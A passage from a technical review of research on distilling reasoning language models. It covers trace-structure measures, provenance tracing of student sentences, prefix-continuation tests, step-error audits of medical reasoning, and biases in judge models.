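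Lee and colleagues found the same thing with a more detailed measure, which counts how often a step with one role links to a step with another. The divergence between QwQ-32B and R1 was only 0.010, even though different companies built them on different base models. It was 0.083 between two ordinary models from the same companies. The kind of task affected the structure more than the choice of model. For example, mathematics problems led to chains of deductions, while science questions led to more checks of a finished solution. Two models could therefore look different only because they answered different mixtures of questions.

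### Abandoned steps and review

Some structural measures also help predict whether a trace will reach the right answer. Feng and colleagues studied ten reasoning models, including R1 and two of its distilled students, on mathematics and science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph and marked the attempts that the model had abandoned. The researchers then calculated

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

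A step counts as failed if the model abandoned it, even if it was correct. In the Game of 24 example, the three correct additions that led to 27 would count as failed. Counting each node of the tree as a step would give a failed-step fraction of 3/7. A trace can also end in a wrong answer without any failed steps.

Feng and colleagues also measured the review ratio, the share of a trace's characters in review passages. Review includes checking, restating or undoing earlier work without making new progress. Another language model labelled the passages and agreed with people on about 90% of the text. But it mislabelled about a sixth of the review text as progress and seldom made the opposite mistake, so the ratios are probably too low.

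Hard questions lead to more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, which could create a misleading correlation between the two. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting 16 traces per question from each model and comparing traces for the same question. Traces with lower failed-step fractions were more often correct for all ten models in both subjects. Traces with lower review ratios were usually more often correct too, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, traces with more review were more often correct.

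An editing experiment suggests that abandoned attempts themselves help cause wrong answers. Feng and colleagues took 80 of R1's incorrect traces, cut each off after its last abandoned attempt, and let R1 continue from there. R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time, compared with 23.8% when they also deleted the abandoned attempt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 16.5% to 27.3% in the same test.

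This could matter for distillation if students learn to explore as widely as their teachers but are worse at returning to a correct line of reasoning. Results from Zeng and colleagues fit that possibility. Their distilled students tried more solutions than the base students, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. The extra attempts still helped on the Game of 24, because a model needs only one correct solution.

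A failed-step fraction of 0.3 for the student and 0.2 for the teacher does not show that the student reasons worse. Feng and colleagues found that models have their own styles of writing and checking, and they warn that comparing such measures across models may give biased results. Their main evidence comes from different traces by the same model. It is safer to calculate how strongly the failed-step fraction predicts a wrong answer for each model separately, and then compare the teacher's result with the student's.

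### Truth, content and order

The tree and the moves don't show whether a step is correct, so that has to be checked separately. The student described earlier followed its teacher's solution to the tank problem but calculated 96 ÷ 8 as 14. Its tree and moves are the same as the teacher's, so it scores 1 on both measures despite its wrong answer.

The trees also leave out content. A model that starts the Game of 24 with 8 + 8 and one that starts with 7 × 4 can produce trees of the same shape. The table of moves also loses some information about order, because it records only which move follows which. One model might calculate three times, verify, and calculate once more, while another calculates once, verifies, and calculates three times. Their tables are identical, although the second model checked its work earlier.

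Content and order need separate measures. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores for comparing the traces that one model writes for the same question in different languages. The content score matches each step with the most similar step in the other trace and averages the similarities in both directions. The order score measures how consistently pairs of steps appear in the same order as their matches. If the teacher's steps are A, B and C and the student's are B, A and C, the content score is 1. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so the order score, in its simplest form, is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

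Sun and colleagues use the name "structural similarity" for a score that measures content, which the tree similarity leaves out. Two studies could therefore report opposite results for "structure" without contradicting each other.

They also calculated the embedding similarity of whole responses, which often disagreed with the content score. Among the quarter of trace pairs with the most similar embeddings, between 52% and 67% were not in the top quarter for content, depending on the model and test. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be 75%. The figure was still between 41% and 60% when two models answered paraphrased questions in English, so translation was not the only cause.

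All the pairs in the main analysis had correct answers in both languages, so these differences were in the reasoning, not the result. To find out which score best reflects what readers notice, Sun and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to rate how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs, all from one Claude model. The ratings correlated moderately with the content score (0.37 and 0.44) and the order score (0.42 and 0.38), but almost not at all with the similarity of whole responses (−0.07 and 0.03). In describing the differences, the annotators mentioned missing reasoning, the level of detail and the order of steps more than wording.

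## Which parts of the student's reasoning come from the teacher?

Models can arrive at similar structures without learning from one another, so a matching diagram can't show where a particular sentence came from. To look for the source, researchers give one model text written by another. They can record the probability the first model assigns to each sentence, or cut the text off partway and have that model complete it.

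### Scoring every sentence with three models

Provenance tracing, a method Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, sorts the sentences in a distilled student's trace by their likely source. Identifying the source by comparing each sentence with one the teacher writes from the same point would be difficult, because a trace can have hundreds of sentences and it is hard to judge whether two differently worded sentences make the same step.

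In provenance tracing, only the distilled student writes anything. Researchers run its finished trace through the teacher, the base student and the distilled student, and record the probability that each model assigns to every token, given the question and the text so far. They then calculate a score for each sentence:

score = exp( (1/n) · Σ log pₖ )

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and pₖ is the probability of the k-th token. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long sentence does not score lower just because it has more tokens. Scoring whole sentences also lets researchers compare models with different tokenizers.

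Suppose a distilled student working on the water-tank problem writes "Check the leak." These are invented probabilities for the three words and the full stop:

| Model | Token probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Base student | 0.01, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Distilled student | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.82 |

Call the three scores T, S and D. Two thresholds, α and β, determine the label, and the first rule that fits applies:

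1. The sentence is shared if no two of the three scores differ by more than α.
2. It is teacher-originated if T − S is greater than β.
3. It is student-originated if S − T is greater than β.
4. Otherwise it is boosted. The teacher and the base student have similar scores, but the distilled student's score is different, and usually higher.

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.15, "Check the leak." counts as teacher-originated, because T is more than 0.4 above S. The base student's low score comes almost entirely from the first token. Once the sentence has begun, the base student would finish it much as the teacher would, so the student seems to have picked up the habit of checking.

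Suppose the student writes "The tank gains 8 litres each minute," with scores of 0.62 for the teacher, 0.58 for the base student and 0.85 for the distilled student. The sentence is boosted rather than shared, because the distilled student's score is more than 0.1 above the other two, and those two differ by only 0.04.

### Where the teacher's sentences appear

Liu and colleagues traced three publicly available models. Two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were students of versions of R1. The third, LIMO-v2, has 32 billion parameters and learned from about 800 solutions by several teachers. Each model generated 16 traces for every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 8 for every science question in GPQA-Diamond.

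Teacher-originated sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the students often analyse the question and plan. On average, teacher-originated and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences at any position. The boosted sentences included more checking and more changes of direction than the shared or student-originated ones. The base students already had these habits to some extent, and distillation seems to have strengthened them.

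The relationship between where sentences came from and whether the answer was correct differed between models. For the two smaller students, correct responses contained more teacher-originated sentences and fewer boosted ones than wrong responses. For LIMO-v2, correct responses contained more teacher-originated sentences only early in the trace, and more boosted sentences later. Liu and colleagues suggest that distillation activates habits the base student already had, not all of which help.

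That is plausible, but the comparison pools responses to different questions. The teacher's way of reasoning may be easier to reproduce on easy questions, which students also get right more often. Comparing correct and wrong traces for the same question, as Feng and colleagues did with abandoned attempts, would remove this problem.

Changing the training data gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues took several teacher solutions to each training question and trained the student on the one with the most teacher-originated sentences. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing at random. In the pair they traced afterwards, the student also wrote more teacher-originated sentences on AIME problems, so the choice of training text affected how it reasoned on new questions. Choosing by count favours long solutions, but choosing the longest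 solution did not work as well.

### What the labels leave open

A sentence counts as teacher-originated if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the base student does. This can happen for reasons largely unrelated to learning the teacher's reasoning. For example, the 7-billion-parameter student's sentences quickly became teacher-originated after about 4,000 tokens. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can only handle about 4,000 tokens of text, so it probably assigned low probabilities to almost anything that came later. The other two students had base models that can handle longer texts, and their traces did not show this change.

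Another reason is that many reasoning models might tend to write the same sentence. Liu and colleagues tested this by tracing a student of R1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of its real teacher. The method then found fewer teacher-originated sentences and relatively many student-originated ones. This is reassuring, but a model that writes more like R1 would be a harder test. Tracing a control student would also help, by showing how many sentences the method attributes to a teacher the student never learned from.

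Labeling a sentence as boosted does not rule out the teacher's influence either. Training on the teacher's solutions may have made the sentence more probable, even if solutions from another source would have had the same effect.

The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. To set α, ten people looked at charts of the scores and picked out sentences where the differences between models seemed negligible. Liu and colleagues chose β for each model and test to separate the categories as cleanly as possible, and got values from 0.1 to 0.2. A sentence with a T − S of 0.12 could therefore be teacher-originated on one test and boosted on another. Liu and colleagues report that the differences between correct and wrong responses kept the same direction when they varied β, but each category's share of sentences is hard to compare across models.

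Small differences in score can also correspond to large differences in probability. If a 20-token sentence scores 0.8 under the teacher and 0.7 under the base student, the whole sentence is about 14 times as probable under the teacher. With α at 0.1, the sentence can still count as shared.

The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many companies do not release. Differences between tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) can also distort the scores. If one model splits "litres" into three tokens, the last two may be almost certain once the first is known, which raises that model's average.

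### Which sentences do the models attend to?

The sentence-importance test in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, described earlier, also has two models read the same text, but it measures attention instead of probability. Attention heads are components of a language model that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads repeatedly attend to a few sentences from much earlier in the text. The researchers identified these heads in each model and scored every sentence by how much attention the heads gave it from text more than four sentences later.

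The teacher and the student scored the same traces, all written by the teacher. Rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on MATH problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The overlap between the two models' five highest-scoring sentences also rose on both tests, by about half a sentence per trace.

Some of the agreement before distillation comes from the method itself. The last five sentences of each trace have no text far enough after them to count, so they score zero in both models. The increase is also hard to interpret. The researchers selected the student's heads again after distillation and used only about six, so part of the change could come from measuring different heads.

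The test has no control student, and it shows only how the student processes the teacher's traces, not how it reasons when it writes its own. Even when a sentence receives a lot of attention, removing it might not change what the model writes next.

### Finishing another model's solution

The other approach is to give a model a prefix, the beginning of a solution it didn't write, and see whether it reaches the right answer. Models can often continue each other's prefixes well without any distillation between them, so a student's success with its teacher's prefixes doesn't by itself show that it learned the teacher's way of reasoning.

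*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) swapped solution prefixes between Gemma and Llama models on 5,000 MATH problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 47.8% of the problems alone. It solved 63.8% when it continued solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from about three-quarters of the way through (measured by cumulative log-probability, not length). With prefixes from a much larger Llama model, it solved only 50.1%.

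Lu and colleagues conclude that swaps work better within a model family, but in this case the prefixes from the other family helped more. Gemma was also the more accurate of the two models that generated prefixes, so the quality of the solutions may have mattered more than their style.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured which correct solutions a student can follow before it trains on them. They collected 1,000 solutions with verified answers and used the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each as prefixes. Three Qwen3 students each wrote four continuations of every prefix. A student's prefix recovery for a solution is the share of its 12 continuations that end in the right answer.

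Half of the solutions were "robust", meaning that the smallest student was likely to succeed on them, and half were "fragile", meaning that it was likely to fail. The two halves had similar lengths. These are the average recovery rates:

| Student | All solutions | Robust | Fragile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% | 46.0 points |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% | 25.8 points |
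| 4 billion | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% | 14.4 points |

For the smallest student, the gap was 65.7 points when it was given a quarter of the solution and 23.4 points when it was given three-quarters. So it could often finish a fragile solution, but only when given most of it.

Larger students clearly followed the solutions more often, but the shrinking gap between robust and fragile solutions exaggerates how much they improved on fragile ones in particular. The researchers chose the fragile solutions because the smallest student did badly on them. Another student would have different weaknesses, so its gap would probably be smaller even if it were no more capable. The robust solutions also left little room for improvement. The audit did not include an empty prefix, so we can't tell whether a student followed a solution or could have solved the problem alone.

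Li, Guo and colleagues relate recovery to how much distillation helps. Training with the reverse KL divergence raised the smallest student's accuracy on olympiad mathematics by 4.3 points but did not change the 4-billion-parameter student's. They suggest that distillation helps less once a student can already follow most correct solutions. However, each student had a different teacher, and the researchers trained all the weights of the two smaller students but only small LoRA add-ons for the larger ones. Either difference could explain part of the result. To find out what a student learned from its teacher, a study would need to measure recovery again after distillation and compare it with a control student's.

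### When the teacher follows the student

The teacher can also continue the student's solutions. This tests whether the teacher's probabilities remain reliable on text it would not have written, as both on-policy distillation and provenance tracing assume. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that they are often unreliable on such text.

The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partway through on-policy distillation, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect student solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each solution at seven points and had the teacher write 16 continuations from each point, along with 16 solutions from scratch.

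For 85 of the incorrect solutions, the teacher solved the problem at least half the time without a prefix. On these, its share of correct continuations fell from 0.82 with no prefix to 0.29 with the longest one. With correct prefixes, the share stayed at 0.93 or above, so prefix length alone can't explain the fall. With a smaller student, the teacher's share fell similarly, from 0.89 to 0.38.

The teacher reached the student's own wrong answer in 1% of its attempts without a prefix and in 35% of its continuations of the longest prefixes. Yet when the researchers asked it to find errors in the same prefixes, a judge model with the correct answer confirmed 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher flagged. That share barely changed as the teacher's continuations got worse, though it doesn't count the errors the teacher missed.

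Other studies found the same pattern. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that teachers' accuracy fell markedly as they continued longer prefixes of incorrect solutions. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter teacher became steadily less accurate as the prefix from a 1.5-billion-parameter student grew. Its confidence in the next token also fell, but stayed much higher when it continued its own prefixes.

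These results suggest that provenance tracing can overstate or understate the teacher's influence. If the student makes a mistake early in its trace, the teacher may assign high probability to the sentences that build on it, even though the teacher would never have made the mistake itself. The method could then attribute to the teacher reasoning that the student started. Elsewhere, unfamiliar text may make the teacher less confident, so its score is too low and the method misses its influence.

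A teacher that gets better at solving problems alone doesn't necessarily get much better at continuing a student's reasoning. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trained a teacher by reinforcement learning to solve problems from the start. Its accuracy at continuing student prefixes rose by only 0.5 points, to 54.2%, while its accuracy at solving problems alone rose much more. Training a teacher on student prefixes helped more with continuing them. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) also concludes that a teacher's solo performance is not enough to judge how well it can guide a student.

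### A weakness that students inherit

Continuation tests can provide good evidence of the teacher's influence when they compare students of different teachers. Li and Goyal (2025) made this comparison in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* with a distraction test. They took questions that a model could solve, cut off its correct trace, and inserted part of a trace the same model had written for a different question. They counted the model as recovered if it still answered the original question correctly.

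Three teachers with similar accuracy on mathematics differed greatly in how often they recovered. On questions that all the models in the study could solve, QwQ-32B recovered 79.7% of the time, Qwen3-32B 71.8%, and AM-Thinking-32B only 33.4%. Li and Goyal then trained two small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from each teacher. After 300 training steps, AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often than the other students, although all the students had similar accuracy on MATH-500.

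Because the base students and the training method were the same, the most likely cause is something in AM-Thinking's solutions other than wrong answers, which the researchers had removed. Li and Goyal attribute the weakness to the teacher's reasoning style, but they did not identify which feature of that style causes it. Reinforcement learning later closed the gap, so testing the students only after that stage would have missed the inherited weakness.

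Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use help on problems they solved at most once in eight attempts. They supplied the opening of a stronger model's trace and let the weaker model continue. On the mathematics problems that were hard for every model tested, no model reached the right answer more than 9.2% of the time. Distilled students did no better with their own teacher's openings than with those of other strong models. These success rates overstate how well the models built on the reasoning, because 18.6% of the openings already contained the correct answer.

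## When the answer is right, are the steps right too?

A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, as one student did in the water-tank example. Studies of distillation rarely look for such steps. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filtered its training data by final answer alone, as is usual. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) used a judge model to sort students' mistakes on competition problems into faulty reasoning, faulty arithmetic and stopping too early, but only in responses that a program had not already marked as correct. One distillation method raised the number of correct responses from 140 to 231 out of 480, but the judge did not examine the steps in those 231.

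Wrong steps often don't lead to a wrong answer, so scoring only the answer misses most of them. Lee and colleagues used their graphs of linked steps to follow each error through a trace. About 80% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, 6% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one.

### An audit of medical reasoning

Jiang and colleagues checked the steps directly in the medical study introduced earlier, which used US medical licensing exam questions. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two solutions for each of 10,178 training questions, and a Qwen3-8B student trained on these solutions with LoRA. The researchers tested the models on 1,273 new questions.

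The base and distilled students each answered every question 64 times, and only each student's most common answer to a question was scored. Accuracy rose from 74.7% before distillation to 84.1% after. When the students answered once, always choosing the most probable token, accuracy rose less, from 72.9% to 76.3%. The distilled student's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the base student's did.

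To check the steps, the researchers took the first of the 64 traces for each question and cut it at its numbered items, or at paragraphs if it had none. The judge model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled every step as correct, wrong or uncertain. Its prompt contained the question, the options, the answer key and a single step. Leaving out the rest of the trace kept a persuasive overall argument from covering for a false claim. A step was wrong if any claim in it was false, and

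step-error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

The researchers also trained a control student on solutions from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. Dividing the published label counts by the number of questions gives the length of an average trace and the number of wrong steps in it:

| | Base student | Control student (weaker teacher) | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
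| Voted accuracy | 74.7% | 78.8% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps per trace | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Wrong steps per trace | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 41.1% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

Distillation brought the student's traces closer to the teacher's in length but moved them further away in accuracy. The number of wrong steps per trace rose by about a third. The step-error rate, the share of steps that are wrong, rose more, by about two-thirds, because the student also wrote fewer correct steps (3.2 per trace, down from 5.6).

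These rates pool all the steps, so questions with long traces count for more. Jiang and colleagues also calculated each question's step-error rate and took the difference between the two students. Over the 1,086 questions that allowed this, the rate rose by an average of 16.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

The student probably did not inherit most of these errors, since the teacher's steps were much more accurate than either student's. The control student's rate rose by about half as much, so the stronger teacher produced the larger gain in answer accuracy but also the larger decline in the quality of the steps. However, the researchers trained each student only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

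The pattern also held on the 784 questions that both students answered correctly, where the step-error rate was 22.1% for the base student and 37.5% for the distilled student. On the 207 questions that both got wrong, the rates were 49.4% and 74.8%. Filtering by answer removes many bad steps, but if a developer kept only the distilled student's correct solutions to train another model, the judge would still mark about 40% of their steps as wrong.

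About a quarter of the increase in step errors came from solutions the teacher wrote after seeing the answer, which made up only 4.3% of the training set. When the teacher had answered a question wrongly five times in a row, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. They trained another student without these solutions and tested it on 500 questions. Its step-error rate increased by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the original student, though again each student was trained only once. These solutions don't explain why the stronger teacher's student did worse than the control student, because the weaker teacher was shown the answer more often, for 11% of its solutions.

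### How answers can improve while steps get worse

Voting can turn a small change in how often a student gives each answer into a large change in its accuracy. Suppose the base student answers a question 64 times, choosing one wrong option 30 times and the right option 26 times, with the other 8 answers scattered. If distillation moves three answers from the wrong option to the right one, the right option wins the vote 29 to 27.

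Jiang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from questions where the correct option was the base student's second choice. There were 196 of these, and after distillation the correct option won the vote on 123. When the base student had never given the correct answer, distillation corrected the vote on only 7 of 48 questions. Overall, the vote went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40, which accounts for the whole gain of 9.4 points. The average share of answers that chose the correct option rose by only 4.7 points.

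The researchers' explanation is that a correct answer shows little about whether the steps are correct. A student can choose the right letter from A to D even if its trace misdescribes a disease, rules out an option for a false reason, or overstates how often a symptom occurs. Training on the teacher's solutions may teach a student which option to prefer and how an expert explanation sounds, without teaching it the medicine it needs to get each sentence right. The step-error rate also rose by 15.1 points on the 951 questions where the base student already had the winning answer, so the extra errors were not confined to hard questions that the student had newly learned to answer.

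This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly. Another possibility is that early mistakes lead to later ones, the problem that on-policy distillation addresses and that Zhang and colleagues also describe. In the audit, the base student's step-error rate did rise from 8.9% in the first fifth of its traces to 46.0% in the last. But this accumulation can't be the whole cause, because Jiang and colleagues found that distillation raised the rate by at least 10 percentage points at every position, including the start, where there are few earlier mistakes to build on. Auditing a student trained by on-policy distillation would help show how much accumulation contributes.

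The distilled student's traces were less reliable than the base student's, but it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often. In both students' traces, steps with such words were about 24 points more likely to be wrong than steps without them. The words could therefore help a reader find weaker steps within a trace, but their frequency would give little warning that the traces had become less reliable overall.

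### Where the pattern was weaker, absent or reversed

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and tests. The accuracies here come from single answers, not votes:

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after | Step-error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical licensing questions | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, same questions | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
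| Qwen3-32B, same questions | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B, same questions | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (another medical test) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Errors in the steps increased less for larger students, as expected if the problem is a lack of knowledge. On MedMCQA, the steps got worse but accuracy did not improve, so the extra errors are not simply a trade-off for better answers.

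The step-error rate on ARC-Challenge did not clearly change. The pooled rate fell by 0.6 points, but the average rate per question rose by 1.1 points, because the distilled student's traces were shorter and a single error makes up a larger share of the steps in a short trace. Jiang and colleagues point out that the base student had little room to improve on this test, and that the explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the teacher's solutions had a higher step-error rate (8.8%) than the base student's.

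Mistral-7B is the one clear reversal in the table, with a step-error rate that fell after distillation. It was the weakest base student by a wide margin, and the researchers suggest that the teacher's solutions gave it basic competence that the other students already had. But the fall is less secure than it looks, because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of the distilled student's steps and only 0.1% of the base student's. If every uncertain step were wrong, the error rate would be about 56.5% before distillation and 56.7% after, so there would be no improvement.

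### Training on traces that are wrong by design

The audit shows that a student trained on accurate teacher solutions can produce less accurate steps. A separate experiment in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) tested what happens when the training traces themselves are wrong. It used questions that come with a passage containing the answer. For example, a passage might list a person's jobs and their dates, and the question might ask who else employed that person during one of the jobs.

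A program wrote the traces instead of a teacher model. Each correct trace named the type of question and then quoted the facts needed to answer it. For the incorrect version, the program chose a wrong type and irrelevant facts. Both versions ended in the right answer, so students trained on the incorrect version practised writing a false trace followed by a correct answer. Because the traces followed fixed rules, a program could check the students' traces without a judge model.

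In each cell below, the first figure is for the student trained on correct traces and the second is for the student trained on incorrect ones:

| Student and test | Right answer | Right question type | Right facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 52.9% / 63.9% | 47.1% / 20.4% | 79.0% / 56.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 39.6% / 45.6% | 39.1% / 18.8% | 79.4% / 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.0% / 79.3% | 60.0% / 21.6% | 81.2% / 75.5% |
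| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 26.3% / 20.3% | 60.4% / 6.9% | 40.6% / 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.7% / 28.9% | 59.9% / 20.0% | 21.4% / 43.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 94.4% / 95.2% | 60.6% / 17.8% | 24.7% / 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 94.4% / 86.2% | 61.7% / 3.5% | 24.7% / 0% |

CoTemp QA tests reasoning about dates, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple stories. Students trained on correct traces gave better answers in four of the seven comparisons, and those trained on incorrect traces did better in the other three. On bAbI, the Qwen student trained on incorrect traces never quoted all the right facts but still answered 95% of the questions correctly. The largest student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 2.7 points higher with correct traces, but with 950 test questions that difference could be chance.

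Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably lead to correct answers. The results support this for the tasks tested, with two reservations. Students trained only on answers did better on CoTemp QA and bAbI than students trained on correct traces, so traces may not have been much use on those tasks. Training on incorrect traces also did not make the students' own traces consistently wrong. On CoTemp QA, students trained on irrelevant facts still quoted the right ones 57% to 75% of the time, and on MARCO they did so more often than students trained on correct traces. Either these students only partly learned to quote irrelevant facts, or the program that checked the facts was lenient.

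The experiment isolates the effect of correctness well, because the two kinds of trace have the same format. It is weaker evidence about distillation, since no teacher wrote the traces and two short steps from a template are much easier to ignore than a long medical argument. In a further test on CoTemp QA, Bhambri and colleagues used R1 as the teacher. Training on R1's traces gave the best answers for all but one student. People who read examples of each kind of trace rated R1's as the hardest to follow and the program's as the easiest.

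### Could the judge have created the result?

Apart from a sample that clinicians checked, the medical audit depends on a judge model, and distillation changes several things that can affect a judge besides the truth of the steps. The distilled student wrote smoother prose than the base student, which used more numbered outlines. Jiang and colleagues tested whether features of the procedure could explain the higher step-error rate by changing them one at a time on the first 500 questions:

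| Change to the procedure | Average increase in step-error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0 points |
| Swap the two students' writing styles | 18.6 points |
| Hide the answer key from the judge | 14.2 points |
| Cut traces into groups of sentences | 13.4 points |
| Cut traces into pieces with a fixed number of words | 15.2 points |

A judge that rewards fluent writing would overlook some of the distilled student's errors, so this bias would make the effect look smaller. But a judge might also penalize a confident tone, which would make the effect look larger. The main prompt told the judge to ignore tone and assess only the facts. With a smaller judge, GLM-4-32B, removing that instruction nearly doubled the pooled increase, from 7.7 to 14.3 points. A study without such an instruction could therefore report an effect that is partly due to style.

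Kimi-K2.6 swapped the styles by rewriting the base student's steps as prose and the distilled student's as numbered outlines. The increase remained. The test is not fully independent, because the same model rewrote the steps, checked that their meaning hadn't changed, and judged them.

The answer key matters most for steps that consider a possible diagnosis, because a judge given the answer may mark a reasonable suggestion of another disease as an error. With the key, the error rate for these steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, the largest change for any kind of step. Without it, on the smaller set of questions, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the average difference per question could be due to chance. The overall loss of accuracy does not depend on the key, but these results give little basis for saying that the student became worst at weighing diagnoses.

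Changing the step boundaries affected the increase only modestly, but it changed the rates themselves much more. When the traces were divided into groups of sentences, the judge marked 60.1% of the base student's groups as wrong, about twice the rate with the original steps. The groups were longer, so each contained more claims that could be false. Two studies may therefore report step-error rates of 30% and 60% for equally accurate traces.

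Kimi-K2.6 marked 4% to 9% of the steps as uncertain. Counting all of those as correct, or all as wrong, left the pooled increase at about 18 points. Two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, marked more than half of the steps as uncertain. Both found more errors after distillation among the steps they marked correct or wrong, but if their uncertain steps were all correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The paper treats these two smaller judges as support for the direction of the result, but they are fairly weak evidence even for that.

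### Judges related to the teacher

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This is a particular problem in distillation, because a student learns to write like its teacher, and researchers often use the teacher or a closely related model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of the same base student on each set of answers. They then used the three teachers to compare the students' responses in pairs.

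Suppose the students of GPT-4o and Gemini are equally good, but each teacher, when acting as judge, prefers its own student's response 60% of the time. Each student then wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. The preference leakage score is the student's win rate under its own teacher minus its average win rate, divided by that average. Here it is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

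| Pair of teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini, so the effect may depend a lot on the particular models. It also weakened when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers, using other judges from the same series reduced the score for the Mistral students from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using judges from older series reduced it to 2.8%.

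The judges favoured their own students' responses without being able to identify them reliably. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time, which suggests the responses carried some recognisable trace of the teacher. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove the teacher's style. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

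That last result is reassuring for step audits, which check whether a claim is true rather than which response is better. But as described earlier, a judge is also prone to accept an error it would have made itself. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models shared errors on biology and psychology questions, then used three of the models to judge answers about law and business. When a judge accepted an answer as correct, it was more likely to be mistaken if the answer came from a model that shared its errors (a rank correlation of about 0.5). Differences in accuracy could explain part of this, because a model that is often wrong gives the judge more wrong answers to accept.

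Not every study finds favouritism. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two student models on feedback that Claude wrote for dental hygiene trainees. If a Claude judge favoured Claude's students, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the students trained on more of Claude's text. The researchers detected no such trend across the two students. Their data also show that simply comparing the judges' scores would mislead, because the judges were strict about different things. The Claude judge gave one student 0.88 for correctness, compared with 0.73 from the GPT judge, but gave the lower score for how well the case supported the feedback. With only 200 test cases and no student trained on another model's text, the study could easily have missed a small bias.

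Another common mistake is to compare how a judge scores its relatives with how it scores everyone else. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families judge one another's responses. By that simple comparison, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen responses by 16.0 points and the Yi judge showed no favouritism. However, Qwen's responses were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst, according to the panel as a whole. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the responses fixed and compared the judges:

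favouritism = support from the related judge − average support from the other judges

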